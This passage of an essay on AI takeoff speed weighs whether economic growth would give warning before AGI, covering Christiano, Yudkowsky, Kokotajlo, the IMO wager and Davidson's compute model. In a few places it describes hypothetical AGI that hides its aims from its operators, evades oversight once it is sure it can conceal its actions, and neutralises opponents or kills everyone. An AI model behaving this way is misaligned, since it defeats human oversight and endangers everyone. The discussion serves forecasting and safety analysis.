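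He admitted that the list is imprecise but preferred it to a precise measure of the wrong thing. However, the list mixes speed with other matters. A single secret project that moved gradually towards AGI over ten years would fail most of the conditions, even though it would be slow in the ordinary sense.

Kokotajlo described two futures in which his measure and Christiano's test disagree. In one, the takeoff is gradual but growth is sudden. Products take years to spread, so output stays on trend while weaker AI makes enormous profits and causes several failures that frighten everybody. Then somebody builds an AGI that hides its real aims, and it neutralises its opponents long before the earlier inventions have spread. Research accelerates soon afterwards. By the time robots and self-driving cars invented several years earlier are common enough to affect output, far more powerful machines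 exist, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. People in this future get their warning from profits and accidents rather than from growth in output.

In the other scenario, the takeoff is fast but growth is gradual. A government takes over the country's major computing centres, works with a leading company and scales up existing designs until it has a human-level AGI. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at handling objects, better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and clever enough to neutralise its opposition. The economy speeds up only gradually because the system is so expensive and is held back by legal restrictions and shortages of computing power. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, although the point of no return passed before the boom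 began.

### A smooth takeoff that fails the test

Christiano's test can also mislead without a loss of control. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a later forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part has a much higher growth rate, it can grow smoothly for years and still be too small to affect the total until shortly before it dominates.

Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. Human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output, *a*, grows *r*-fold every year. Total output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ra* a year later, so it doubles within the year once 1 + *ra* = 2(1 + *a*), or *a* = 1/(*r* − 2). If *r* is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a single year. If *r* is greater than 2, AI output was *a*/*r*⁴ four years before that doubling began, so total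 output grew by a factor of (1 + *a*)/(1 + *a*/*r*⁴) over those four years.

| Yearly growth of AI output (*r*) | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Growth in each of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | 1%, 2%, 9%, 33% |

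A slow takeoff requires the four-year factor to be at least 2. Setting it equal to 2 gives *r*⁴(3 − *r*) = 2, so the dividing line between slow and fast is *r* ≈ 2.97. If AI output more than triples each year, the takeoff counts as fast, even though it never jumps.

But a fast takeoff in this sense can still give some warning. When *r* is 4, growth reaches 9% two years before the one-year doubling begins and 33% one year before. When *r* is 10, people would see only one extraordinary year, with output up 11%, before the doubling. Statisticians publish figures after the fact, so the usable warning would be shorter still. The model does not include a point of no return, so it can't show whether even the 9% would come in time.

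The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Christiano noted that ordinary growth counts towards the four-year doubling. If human output grows 3% a year instead of staying fixed, the dividing line moves from just under 3 to about 3.2.

He thought the larger error was to assume that AI and human output simply add up. People and AI are clearly complements today, meaning they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, and even modest complementarity slows the takeoff significantly. Current AI, for example, can only handle tasks up to a certain length, and he guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that this limit alone would make the takeoff unambiguously slow. One reader thought complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice. Economists' models of bottlenecks, which became prominent in the debate from 2023, are largely about this question.

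Christiano expected other things to slow the takeoff too. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as labour, so doubling the number of researchers would not double the results. Part of the progress also came from rapid growth in investment, which would be hard to sustain once companies were spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

He also saw reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Few people work on AI research, but most AI systems might, so progress could speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people rather than billions and was still a small part of the economy. At the time, running more AI systems brought very little economic return, but he expected that return to rise steeply, so the value of AI could accelerate just before the transformation.

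Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by his own test from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that was on worlds close to the dividing line, and he gave less than 10% to a really abrupt change. He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AGI technology would earn before it became transformative. He guessed that this revenue was already in the billions of dollars and growing perhaps two- to fourfold a year. If it reached tens of trillions, a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investments in AGI.

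### Half the basket

Even a large real change might not show up fully in measured output. Statisticians combine haircuts, houses and computer chips into one number by weighting each by its price. If AI makes something almost free, that thing gets almost no weight.

Suppose the basket of everything people buy costs $100, and $50 of that goes on things AI can learn to make cheaply. If AI makes those things ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same income buys 1.82 baskets. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs half a cent more than $50, and the income buys just under 2. The first tenfold improvement raises measured output by 82%, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only about 10%. A world in which half of all goods are practically free would surely be far stranger than one would expect from that last 10%. This matters to anyone who, like Christiano, cares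 about whether everything is already going crazy.

The example assumes that people want the two halves in fixed proportions. If they instead kept spending half their income on the cheap half, they would buy ever more of it. A chained index, which regularly updates its weights and is now used by most rich countries, would then show output rising about 3-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. The problem is therefore serious only if people soon have enough of whatever AI makes cheap.

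*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) shows how much measured growth depends on which prices are used. In its example, an economy makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass output rises to 15 units while apple output stays the same. At the old prices, total output triples, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it grows only 1.36-fold, from $3.30 to $4.50. American statisticians now use a chained index, which takes a kind of average of the two growth figures and here gives about 2-fold growth.

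US output has grown about sixfold since 1960 by official figures, while Wentworth conservatively guessed that the cost of a transistor had fallen by a factor of a trillion. He concluded that over long periods output mostly tracks production of the goods that technology has changed least. He therefore thought smooth growth in the past was basically no evidence about whether AI progress would be smooth. Even after a huge jump in AI, he thought the output curve would look smooth in hindsight, because some goods would not have become cheaper.

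That is a good objection to using the long record of steady growth as evidence against a jump, but it weakens the warning argument less, because that argument concerns what people see at the time. Wentworth noted that under the chained method, dramatic growth in one sector does raise measured output for a few years, until its prices have fallen far enough. Those few years might be enough warning. But one reader of his essay drew a stronger conclusion, that GDP cannot serve as a fire alarm even in a slow takeoff.

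### Who still relies on output

Some people defended statisticians for giving cheap goods less weight. In 1960 a transistor might have helped plan a moon mission or run a bank, while an additional one today helps somebody watch videos, so it makes sense to count today's for less. That is a good reason to trust output as a measure of what people gain from additional goods, but not as a measure of risk, because a system can be very dangerous even when another hour of its work is worth little to a consumer.

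Christiano was the most important defender of the view that growth would accelerate before the point of no return. Kokotajlo, reviewing his own essay about a year later, reported that Christiano still held this view. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This answers the scenario in which research advances faster than products, provided that customers can adopt products as quickly as firms can develop them, but it doesn't apply to a government that keeps its systems to itself.

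Others doubted that regulation would hold growth back for long. A country might tolerate strict rules that took a fraction off a 2% or 3% growth rate, but not when its rivals were growing at 20% or 30%. That seems plausible once some country is booming, but it does not guarantee that any country will boom early enough to give warning.

Output is also concrete and fairly easy to measure. In his replies to objections, Kokotajlo accepted that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide, and he wanted to see somebody explore it. Investors can respond to an expected boom before it happens, so share prices avoid part of the delay.

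These views lead to different conclusions from a year of ordinary growth. Kokotajlo later reasoned that if human-level AGI were to arrive in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. He saw no sign that this was coming. Kokotajlo mostly took the lack of signs as evidence that such growth would not come before AGI, whereas he understood Christiano to take it mostly as evidence that AGI was more than ten years away.

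## 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano on what would be seen beforehand

Yudkowsky thought a year of ordinary growth was no evidence about how close AGI was, because growth would stay ordinary until the end. He and Christiano argued about this for several days in September 2021 on the chat service Discord, after Yudkowsky had gone through Christiano's 2018 essay. Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at its usual rate, which he put at about 5% a year and Christiano at 3 or 4%, until an AGI killed everyone within seconds. If an AI then consumed the solar system in a few days, he was willing to call that Christiano's one-year doubling of output, but he was sure no four-year doubling would come before it.

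Yudkowsky expected world output to grow smoothly because it is the sum of many things, most of them made in several stages, and any slow stage can hold up the rest. A leap in one stage therefore barely moves the total. He thought only something that could bypass the human economy, such as an AGI building its own molecular machinery, would break the trend.

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added an argument that Yudkowsky endorsed. For a four-year doubling to come first, researchers must be able to build an AI that can double the world economy but doesn't lead to superintelligence within four years. Somebody must choose to build it, firms must spot the opportunities and take them, and regulators must let them. If there were five such conditions, each with a 70% chance, there would be only a 17% chance that all five held.

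That calculation treats the conditions as independent, which they aren't. If AI is hugely profitable, firms are more likely to build it, buy it and lobby for permission to use it. Yudkowsky's scenario also depends on several conditions. Somebody must reach AGI before weaker systems pay off, and the AGI must be both hostile and able to win immediately. A long list of conditions makes any specific future look unlikely, so the arguments about each condition matter more than the length of the list.

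### Almost the same technology, almost none of the impact

Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse system always comes before AGI, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, there was a pile that could almost sustain one. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they don't get 10% of the way to the Moon. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions launched a year before it.

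Yudkowsky thought a small technical advance could have a large impact in two ways. A small addition to known techniques can greatly increase an AI's ability, as when AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go. A small gain in ability can also change how an AI behaves. An AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has good reason to behave well, because they would catch it. It loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything.

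Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything changes. Progress is steady throughout, but nobody at the time knows how to draw the graph that would show it.

Christiano had answered earlier that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why the leap took so long but not why it was possible. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to chipping stone and outwitting rivals into one that could build reactors. So designs with such broad abilities exist, and developers might find one before weaker systems had spread through the economy.

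Christiano then questioned how big the leap had been. He thought humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in having bigger brains and more of the changes already under way in primates. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among humans, he put chimpanzees about four standard deviations below the average person, or at an IQ of about 40. Yudkowsky thought this plainly wrong, partly because many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains rather than small ones. He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, hadn't become generally intelligent. They didn't settle the disagreement, and I doubt anyone could settle the economic question this way, since nobody knows which animals today's AI systems resemble.

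Christiano's more useful reply was that big jumps happen mostly where few people are working, because in a crowded field somebody has already taken the easy gains. He used Go as an example. By his reckoning, programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which players use to predict who will beat whom. DeepMind's strongest version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at that rate but took five. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the measurements, he still thought AlphaGo was probably ten years ahead of schedule.

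The jump in Go was large, and Christiano admitted it was larger than he had first said. But before DeepMind, Go programs were mostly the work of individuals and small groups, and a large company could move far ahead simply by entering the field. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions, where no newcomer could do the same. He would be surprised if somebody spent $1 billion on research and then earned $100 billion a year from it. For Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, he guessed revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

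Yudkowsky answered that heavy investment in AI need not mean heavy investment in the key route to AGI. Many companies were investing billions in better software when a team of about fifteen people built AlphaGo, and no other team of that size was attempting anything like it. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the key route before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if a trillion dollars were going into AI as a whole. Christiano's argument depends on many people already knowing about that route and pursuing it, which Yudkowsky thought possible but saw no reason to assume.

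I think this is the crux of their disagreement about jumps, and it is at least partly factual. Christiano reasonably argued that a new method usually starts out worse than the established one and takes years of work to overtake it, so in a big field people notice and start investing before it catches up. This makes a surprise from an obscure line of research less likely. The argument is weaker if the new method is developed secretly, and he acknowledged that private projects can look sudden from outside.

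### The threshold for self-improvement

Christiano's answer on self-improvement was that AI will be mediocre at it before it is great. Yudkowsky thought this badly misjudged how feedback works. He returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile, this time in terms of its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. In a pile that starts with 1,000 fissions, the reaction dies out within 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999. If the factor is just 0.2% higher, at 1.001, there are about 22 million fissions in the 10,000th generation.

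In Yudkowsky's view, an AI just below the threshold improves itself a little and stops, while one just above it keeps going. AI would still pass through a stage of being mediocre at self-improvement, but that stage could last a month or even an hour rather than five years. He noted that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms.

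Christiano answered that human researchers are already improving AI, so an AI that improves itself much more slowly than they do makes little difference. It becomes important when it is about as fast as they are. If AI doubles its output every year under human direction, he expected the doubling time to fall to six months, then three months and so on, once AI takes over the research. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than in a year.

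The reactor analogy is compatible with this. A pile with a factor of 1.001 takes nearly 700 generations to double, so growth just above the threshold is very slow per generation. Whether it looks like an explosion depends on how long a generation takes and how quickly the factor keeps rising, and the analogy can't establish either for AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to identifying their disagreement when Christiano asked how long a given AI, left to itself, would need to reach runaway improvement. He guessed that this time was halving every year or so. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so a system that needed two years would exist about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would run away first. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years earlier. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster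 who had joined the discussion, suggested that the AI systems of the time would never get there on their own, and that the two men disagreed about how long the first system that could would take. Yudkowsky expected that time to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then to shrink with later systems. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

Even Christiano's version leaves limited time. Six months, plus three, plus one and a half, and so on, adds up to one year, so the warning has to come mostly from what AI did before it took over the research. He accepted that a scenario without such a warning was coherent, but thought it unlikely. In that scenario, AI substitutes perfectly for researchers, earlier systems have had no effect on the physical economy, and the software improves explosively before any factory changes. He also said that a sudden takeoff would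 be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for some unrelated reason and then one day changed their minds.

### Regulation as a barrier to growth

Yudkowsky's remaining reason, which would apply even if AI improved as smoothly as Christiano expected, was that governments and large organisations would stop weaker AI from doing much for output. He gave the example of the Covid vaccine, which scientists could already design in about a day. The rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would save almost no time. He wrote that countries could double their output by opening their borders and building houses, but had made both illegal or very difficult. He expected them to do the same to AIs that build houses.

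Yudkowsky also argued that perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and to hiring across borders in place, because they aren't about language. He said a car that handles 99% of road situations has almost no economic value, although it would be very valuable in a new city built around it with no other cars on the road. He expected the company whose AI ended the world to have the technology for a true self-driving car, but he thought regulators wouldn't have approved the car until a few years later. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was serious when he said that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

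Yudkowsky made an exception for products that escape regulation. Bitcoin grew enormous because nobody managed to stop it, while e-gold, an earlier digital currency, ran into legal trouble. He concluded that an improvement succeeds only if it is clever enough to get around the rules. If so, smooth progress in AI could have almost no economic effect for a long period and then a sudden one.

Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. He said nobody expects housing and healthcare to lead an economic explosion, because they change slowly and have little effect on the rest of production. He pointed instead to factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into data centres. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Cotra added that much of the gain could come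 in research, manufacturing and shipping, where regulators interfere less and no consumer is involved. Google was already using machine learning to manage the load on its own chips.

Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded that countries would differ much. He pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders and that its regulators tend to make the same mistakes. He also thought managing chips would bring only a small gain that would soon run out. He took software more seriously, though he suspected even ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world output much.

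A rough calculation suggests how much of the economy regulators would have to close to AI for his argument to hold. Suppose they keep AI out of 80% of the economy and that part doesn't grow, while output in the other 20% doubles every year. Total output then grows 20% in the first year, 33% in the second and 50% in the third. If only 2% of the economy is open to AI, total output grows 2%, 4%, 7.5% and 14% in the first four years. Shrinking the open part tenfold delays the boom by a little over three years but doesn't prevent it.

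So regulation alone can't keep output on trend if even a small open sector grows this fast. But three years may be all that matters if AGI is close, which makes the argument from regulation stronger for people who expect AGI soon. The calculation also assumes prices in the open sector don't fall. As they fall, measured output will understate the change, for the reasons Wentworth gave.

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Regulators approved them city by city over many years, so Christiano was right that some places would allow the technology, and Yudkowsky was right that approval would take a long time.

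### What Christiano said people would see

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what the world would look like before the end if Christiano was right. Christiano's answers are more specific than the four-year doubling of output, and most concern investment, which should change before output does.

| Christiano's sign | Yudkowsky's response |
|---|---|
| Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research | Bureaucracy would stop much of this from raising output, though the spending itself might add hundreds of billions a year |
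| Chip manufacturing expands massively and bids up the price of its inputs | Part of a picture he called nearly prohibited on his model |
| Soaring share prices finance trillions in AI and chip research, and revenue is probably in the trillions too | The same, and the point at which he said so |
| Google and its peers make up 10 to 20% of the US economy, when Google alone was about 1% | No direct answer |
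| World output grows 10% in one year | Not forbidden, but he would accept it as a sign that Christiano was right if AI was clearly the cause |

Yudkowsky's phrase was "pretty darn prohibited". He had doubts about the share prices in particular, because Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel. For comparison, Christiano estimated that the world was then spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research.

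They later discussed what single projects would cost. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion, an outside observer should begin, weakly, to think that the world looked like Christiano's. Christiano's estimate for the whole effort, including chip factories and data centres, was around $10 trillion, and Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's view predicted spending on that scale perhaps twenty times more strongly than his own did. (By 2026 the investment signs are well advanced, with the Stargate venture alone promising up to $500 billion for AI infrastructure, while world growth remains ordinary.)

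Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were excitedly preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels, they would clearly be in the world Christiano predicted. Christiano expected something like that, but only after the four-year doubling had begun, so it would be a poor early warning.

Christiano also said it would count against his view if AI looked very capable but added little value, or if Google automated its own work in a giant project with no large effect on the outside economy. He said that no AI would pass a competent Turing test, in which skilled judges try hard to tell it from a person, before the four-year doubling unless that AI was also economically valuable. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view, he said, if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

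These commitments are useful, but not all of them are about whether there would be a warning. Heavy investment shows that investors expect large profits, but they can be wrong. Christiano thought 10% growth before a catastrophe was very likely, but added that it might come too late to help. Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond sensibly even to a clear sign. He noted that Covid was a smooth and fairly predictable process, yet governments didn't scramble to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses.

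### The Olympiad wager

Christiano wanted to make bets with Yudkowsky. He complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past events such as AlphaGo as surprises for people with Christiano's views, but made no predictions that could turn out wrong. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending current trends, because he expected business as usual until the world started to end. Christiano pointed out that this made a bet on growth awkward, because Yudkowsky couldn't win it before everyone was dead.

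In November 2021 they found an event that could support Yudkowsky's view earlier, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a contest for school students, with six very hard problems over two days. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2024 at about 1%, and by the end of 2025 at under 4%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more by the end of 2025. Forecasts on the site Metaculus were at about 8% for 2025 at the time, so Christiano was not unusually sceptical.

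Christiano raised his estimate after finding from past exams that contestants could win gold with four of the six problems more often than he had remembered. His final odds, published in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, were 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem at any contest from 2022 to 2025 and 8% for an AI winning gold. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest, but used the third if the sixth was geometry, or if the third was combinatorics and the sixth algebra.

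The terms followed the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition to build a gold-medal AI. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, summarised them as requiring an AI that was built before the contest and kept to the time limits. Christiano had said he didn't care whether the developers released the system publicly. There was some confusion about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano said, in a clarification quoted in the Manifold question, that he had meant the contest when he settled on 8%.

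The stake was one "bit" of credibility, which is a factor of two. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal should double the odds an observer gives to Yudkowsky being the better guide. The absence of a gold medal would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* calculated that, for a similar bet in play money with each man starting with 1,000, Christiano should stake 333 against Yudkowsky's 37.

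In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold, but they took up to three days on some problems, far longer than contestants get. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 contest within its time limits. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The contest's markers graded Google's proofs, and OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its answers.

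This meets the substance of the bet on either reading of the deadline. A strict reader could object that the Grand Challenge originally required proofs that a computer could check, and these systems wrote theirs in ordinary English. That seems a minor point, since nobody doubts that the proofs were correct.

The event Christiano gave a 4% chance didn't happen. Neither system solved the sixth problem in 2025. Google's system solved the sixth in 2024, but under his rule the third problem counted that year, because the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, and the system didn't solve the third.

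The result modestly favours Yudkowsky, who also thought a gold medal unlikely, but less so than Christiano did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement by about two to one on questions like this one. The result is also evidence against the common habit of assuming a milestone is far off because nobody has come close yet. Yudkowsky had warned that confident claims about what won't happen soon are seldom reliable more than about two years ahead.

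The gold medal is much weaker evidence about jumps. A year earlier, an AI had come within one point of gold, though it was slower and people had to translate the problems for it. Theorem-proving also received little investment in 2021, and Christiano had always expected faster progress in such fields. That doesn't excuse his forecast, since he still gave gold only an 8% chance, but it does make the case a poor model for an industry that is already spending hundreds of billions.

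The wager also did not test whether weaker AI would transform the economy before AGI. Christiano said in the original exchange that a gold medal could come "well before massive economic impact", and that only its coming so soon would surprise him. Both views therefore allow for an AI that wins a school mathematics contest while economic output grows as usual.

The gold medal does affect when the economic signs should appear, however. In 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal would be fairly strong evidence for earlier AI, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. If he still expects the economy to accelerate years before transformative AI, he has to expect that acceleration sooner too, so each further year of ordinary growth should count more against his view than it did when they made the bet.

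## 2023 to 2025: models of how automation shows up in output

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had a way to calculate how long AI would stay just short of artificial general intelligence. In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, published a model that estimates this time in years. Meanwhile, economists' largest estimates of how much AI would add to growth were hundreds of times their smallest.

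### Davidson's gap

Davidson measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that somebody could in principle do remotely, so it includes a plumber's decision about what to fix but not turning the wrench. He chose 20% because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while AI that could automate 50% might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half, so AI that did a fifth of their work would be worth some $10 trillion a year.

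He then estimated how much harder AGI would be to build than the 20% system, measured in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is thin. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which implies a gap of about 90,000. He also made a much smaller estimate from human brains. A 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so by an extrapolation he called heroic, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which would be enough. A model ten times larger needs perhaps 100 times the computation to train,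 so the gap would be perhaps 100. He also noted that handing over part of a job is awkward, so AI that firms can easily use for a fifth of their work might arrive only a little before AI that can do all of it.

### Research that speeds itself up

The length of the takeoff also depends on how fast effective compute grows. It grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending on the largest training run. In Davidson's full model, crossing the gap took about 12 years with human effort alone. When he let AI take over tasks in chip and software research as it became able to do them, the time fell to about five years.

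Davidson offered a simple calculation that gives nearly the same speed-up. Let *x* be the distance still to cover, falling from 1 to 0, with takeoff starting at *x* = 0.8. At a constant speed of 1, takeoff lasts 0.8 units of time. If the speed is instead 1/*x*, progress gets faster as less remains to automate. Each small step then takes *x* times as long as before, so takeoff lasts 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, and is 2.5 times as fast.

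By this calculation, the takeoff would also be uneven. Half of the time has passed when *x*² = 0.32, or *x* ≈ 0.57, so in a three-year takeoff AI would go from 20% of tasks to about 43% in the first eighteen months and to 100% in the next eighteen.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varying inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years. In a tenth of the runs it was under 0.8 years, and in another tenth over 12.5 years. The median was shorter than five years partly because the gap can't be wide if AGI is fairly easy to build, and partly because AI might automate research on AI sooner than other work. When he assumed that AGI needs far less computation, the median fell to 1.7 years. On this model, people who expect AGI soon should also expect a shorter takeoff, which would leave less time to see warning signs in the economy.

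Davidson thought the simulation ignored both sudden jumps, which would shorten takeoff, and many practical delays, which would lengthen it, so he didn't take its output as his own forecast. His median was still three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

### Could readily, or does

AI could "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone doing the task. A task meets this definition even if no firm makes the changes. The three-year forecast is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and output might hardly change during those years.

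The model calculates world output on the assumption that firms adopt every system at once. Open Philanthropy published the median doubling times, which I converted into yearly growth rates.

| Years before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | about 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | about 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | about 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | about 170% |

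At face value, this is a fairly strong warning. Growth would be three times its usual rate five years before AGI. Interpolating between the rows, output would grow about 1.9-fold in the four years before it first doubled within one year, which narrowly fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. (This is rough, because the medians for different dates can come from different runs.)

Davidson warned that these growth rates are very probably too high, because the model has no diffusion lag, the delay between a technology's first working version and its wide use. If firms took five years to adopt what AI could do, growth when AGI arrived would be about 9%, the table's figure for five years earlier. With a ten-year lag, it would be an ordinary 3%. Slower growth would also leave less money for chips and delay AGI somewhat.

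Davidson expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulations and no customers to win over. If he is right, AI would speed up its own development before it changed most workplaces. He therefore thought that the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to kill everyone would be many years shorter than the model implied. It could plausibly even be negative, with the danger coming before the boom, as Kokotajlo feared.

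### What bottlenecks do to the total

Even if firms adopted AI immediately, bottlenecks could hold output back. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions. When it is anywhere below one, output has a ceiling as long as some necessary task remains scarce.

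Suppose the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks, with quantities *A* and *B* and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*).

If *A* and *B* both start at 1, output is 1. If AI then does the first group in unlimited quantity, the term 0.5/*A* falls to zero and output rises to 2*B*, which is 2, so unlimited output in half of the economy only doubles the total. Most of this gain comes early, since a tenfold increase in *A* already raises output to 1.82.

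Total output is higher if the workers whose tasks AI took over move to the other group. That group then has twice as many workers, so *B* becomes 2 and output becomes 4.

If AI can do 80% of tasks, the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2. Unlimited output in the automated group then raises the total to 5*B*, a fivefold increase if nobody changes jobs. If everybody moves to the remaining fifth, *B* rises to 5 and the total to 25. With workers moving this way, automating the first 50% of tasks adds 3 to output, and automating the next 30% adds another 21.

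If workers can move between tasks, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − σ)) for any elasticity σ below one, where *s* is the share of tasks AI does. Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity of two-thirds, which allows an eightfold gain at 50% automation. The next table shows how the elasticity affects timing. In it, AI produces 1,000 times the original quantity of each task it can do, and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks.

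| Elasticity | Output at 20% of tasks | At 50% | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 0.67 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 76 | 1,000 |

The stronger the bottleneck, the more of the output gain comes from automating the last tasks. Automating the last fifth of tasks multiplies output about 13-fold in the bottom row and about 117-fold in the top one. An economy with strong bottlenecks could therefore look far from a boom shortly before full automation.

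But bottlenecks can't hide large-scale automation. Even in the top row, output grows 2.5-fold when AI does half of all tasks. If that took ten years, growth would be almost 10% a year. For growth to look normal while AI does half of all tasks, automation must be very slow or AI must be little better than the workers it replaces.

The table leaves out machines and buildings, which people and AI both need. Davidson's guess, which he called wild, was that if AI did all cognitive work and nobody built any more physical capital, output would rise about sixfold, while progress in chip research would speed up about a hundredfold. If this is even roughly right, bottlenecks would limit research much less than the economy as a whole, and research would accelerate first.

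### Would AGI make growth explode?

In 2023, Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at the group Epoch, debated whether AI would cause explosive growth. *The Great Inflection* defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. For income per person, that means about 20% a year. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

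Besiroglu relied on the standard account of why ideas matter for growth, which is that any number of people can use the same idea at once. If the world had twice as many workers and machines, it could produce twice as much with existing ideas, and the extra workers would also discover new ones, so output would more than double. Slow population growth has limited this process until now, but AI workers could multiply as fast as people could build chips to run them. Besiroglu thought earlier inventions such as electricity hadn't accelerated growth because none could replace people in general.

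Clancy answered with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing things requires many different tasks, all of them essential. Suppose machines take over 1% of those tasks each year, and the freed workers help with the others. If ideas also get harder to find, so that each task needs 1% more work every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. This fits the twentieth century, when people automated a great deal and American growth hardly changed. For growth to explode, automation would have to become much faster or reach 100%.

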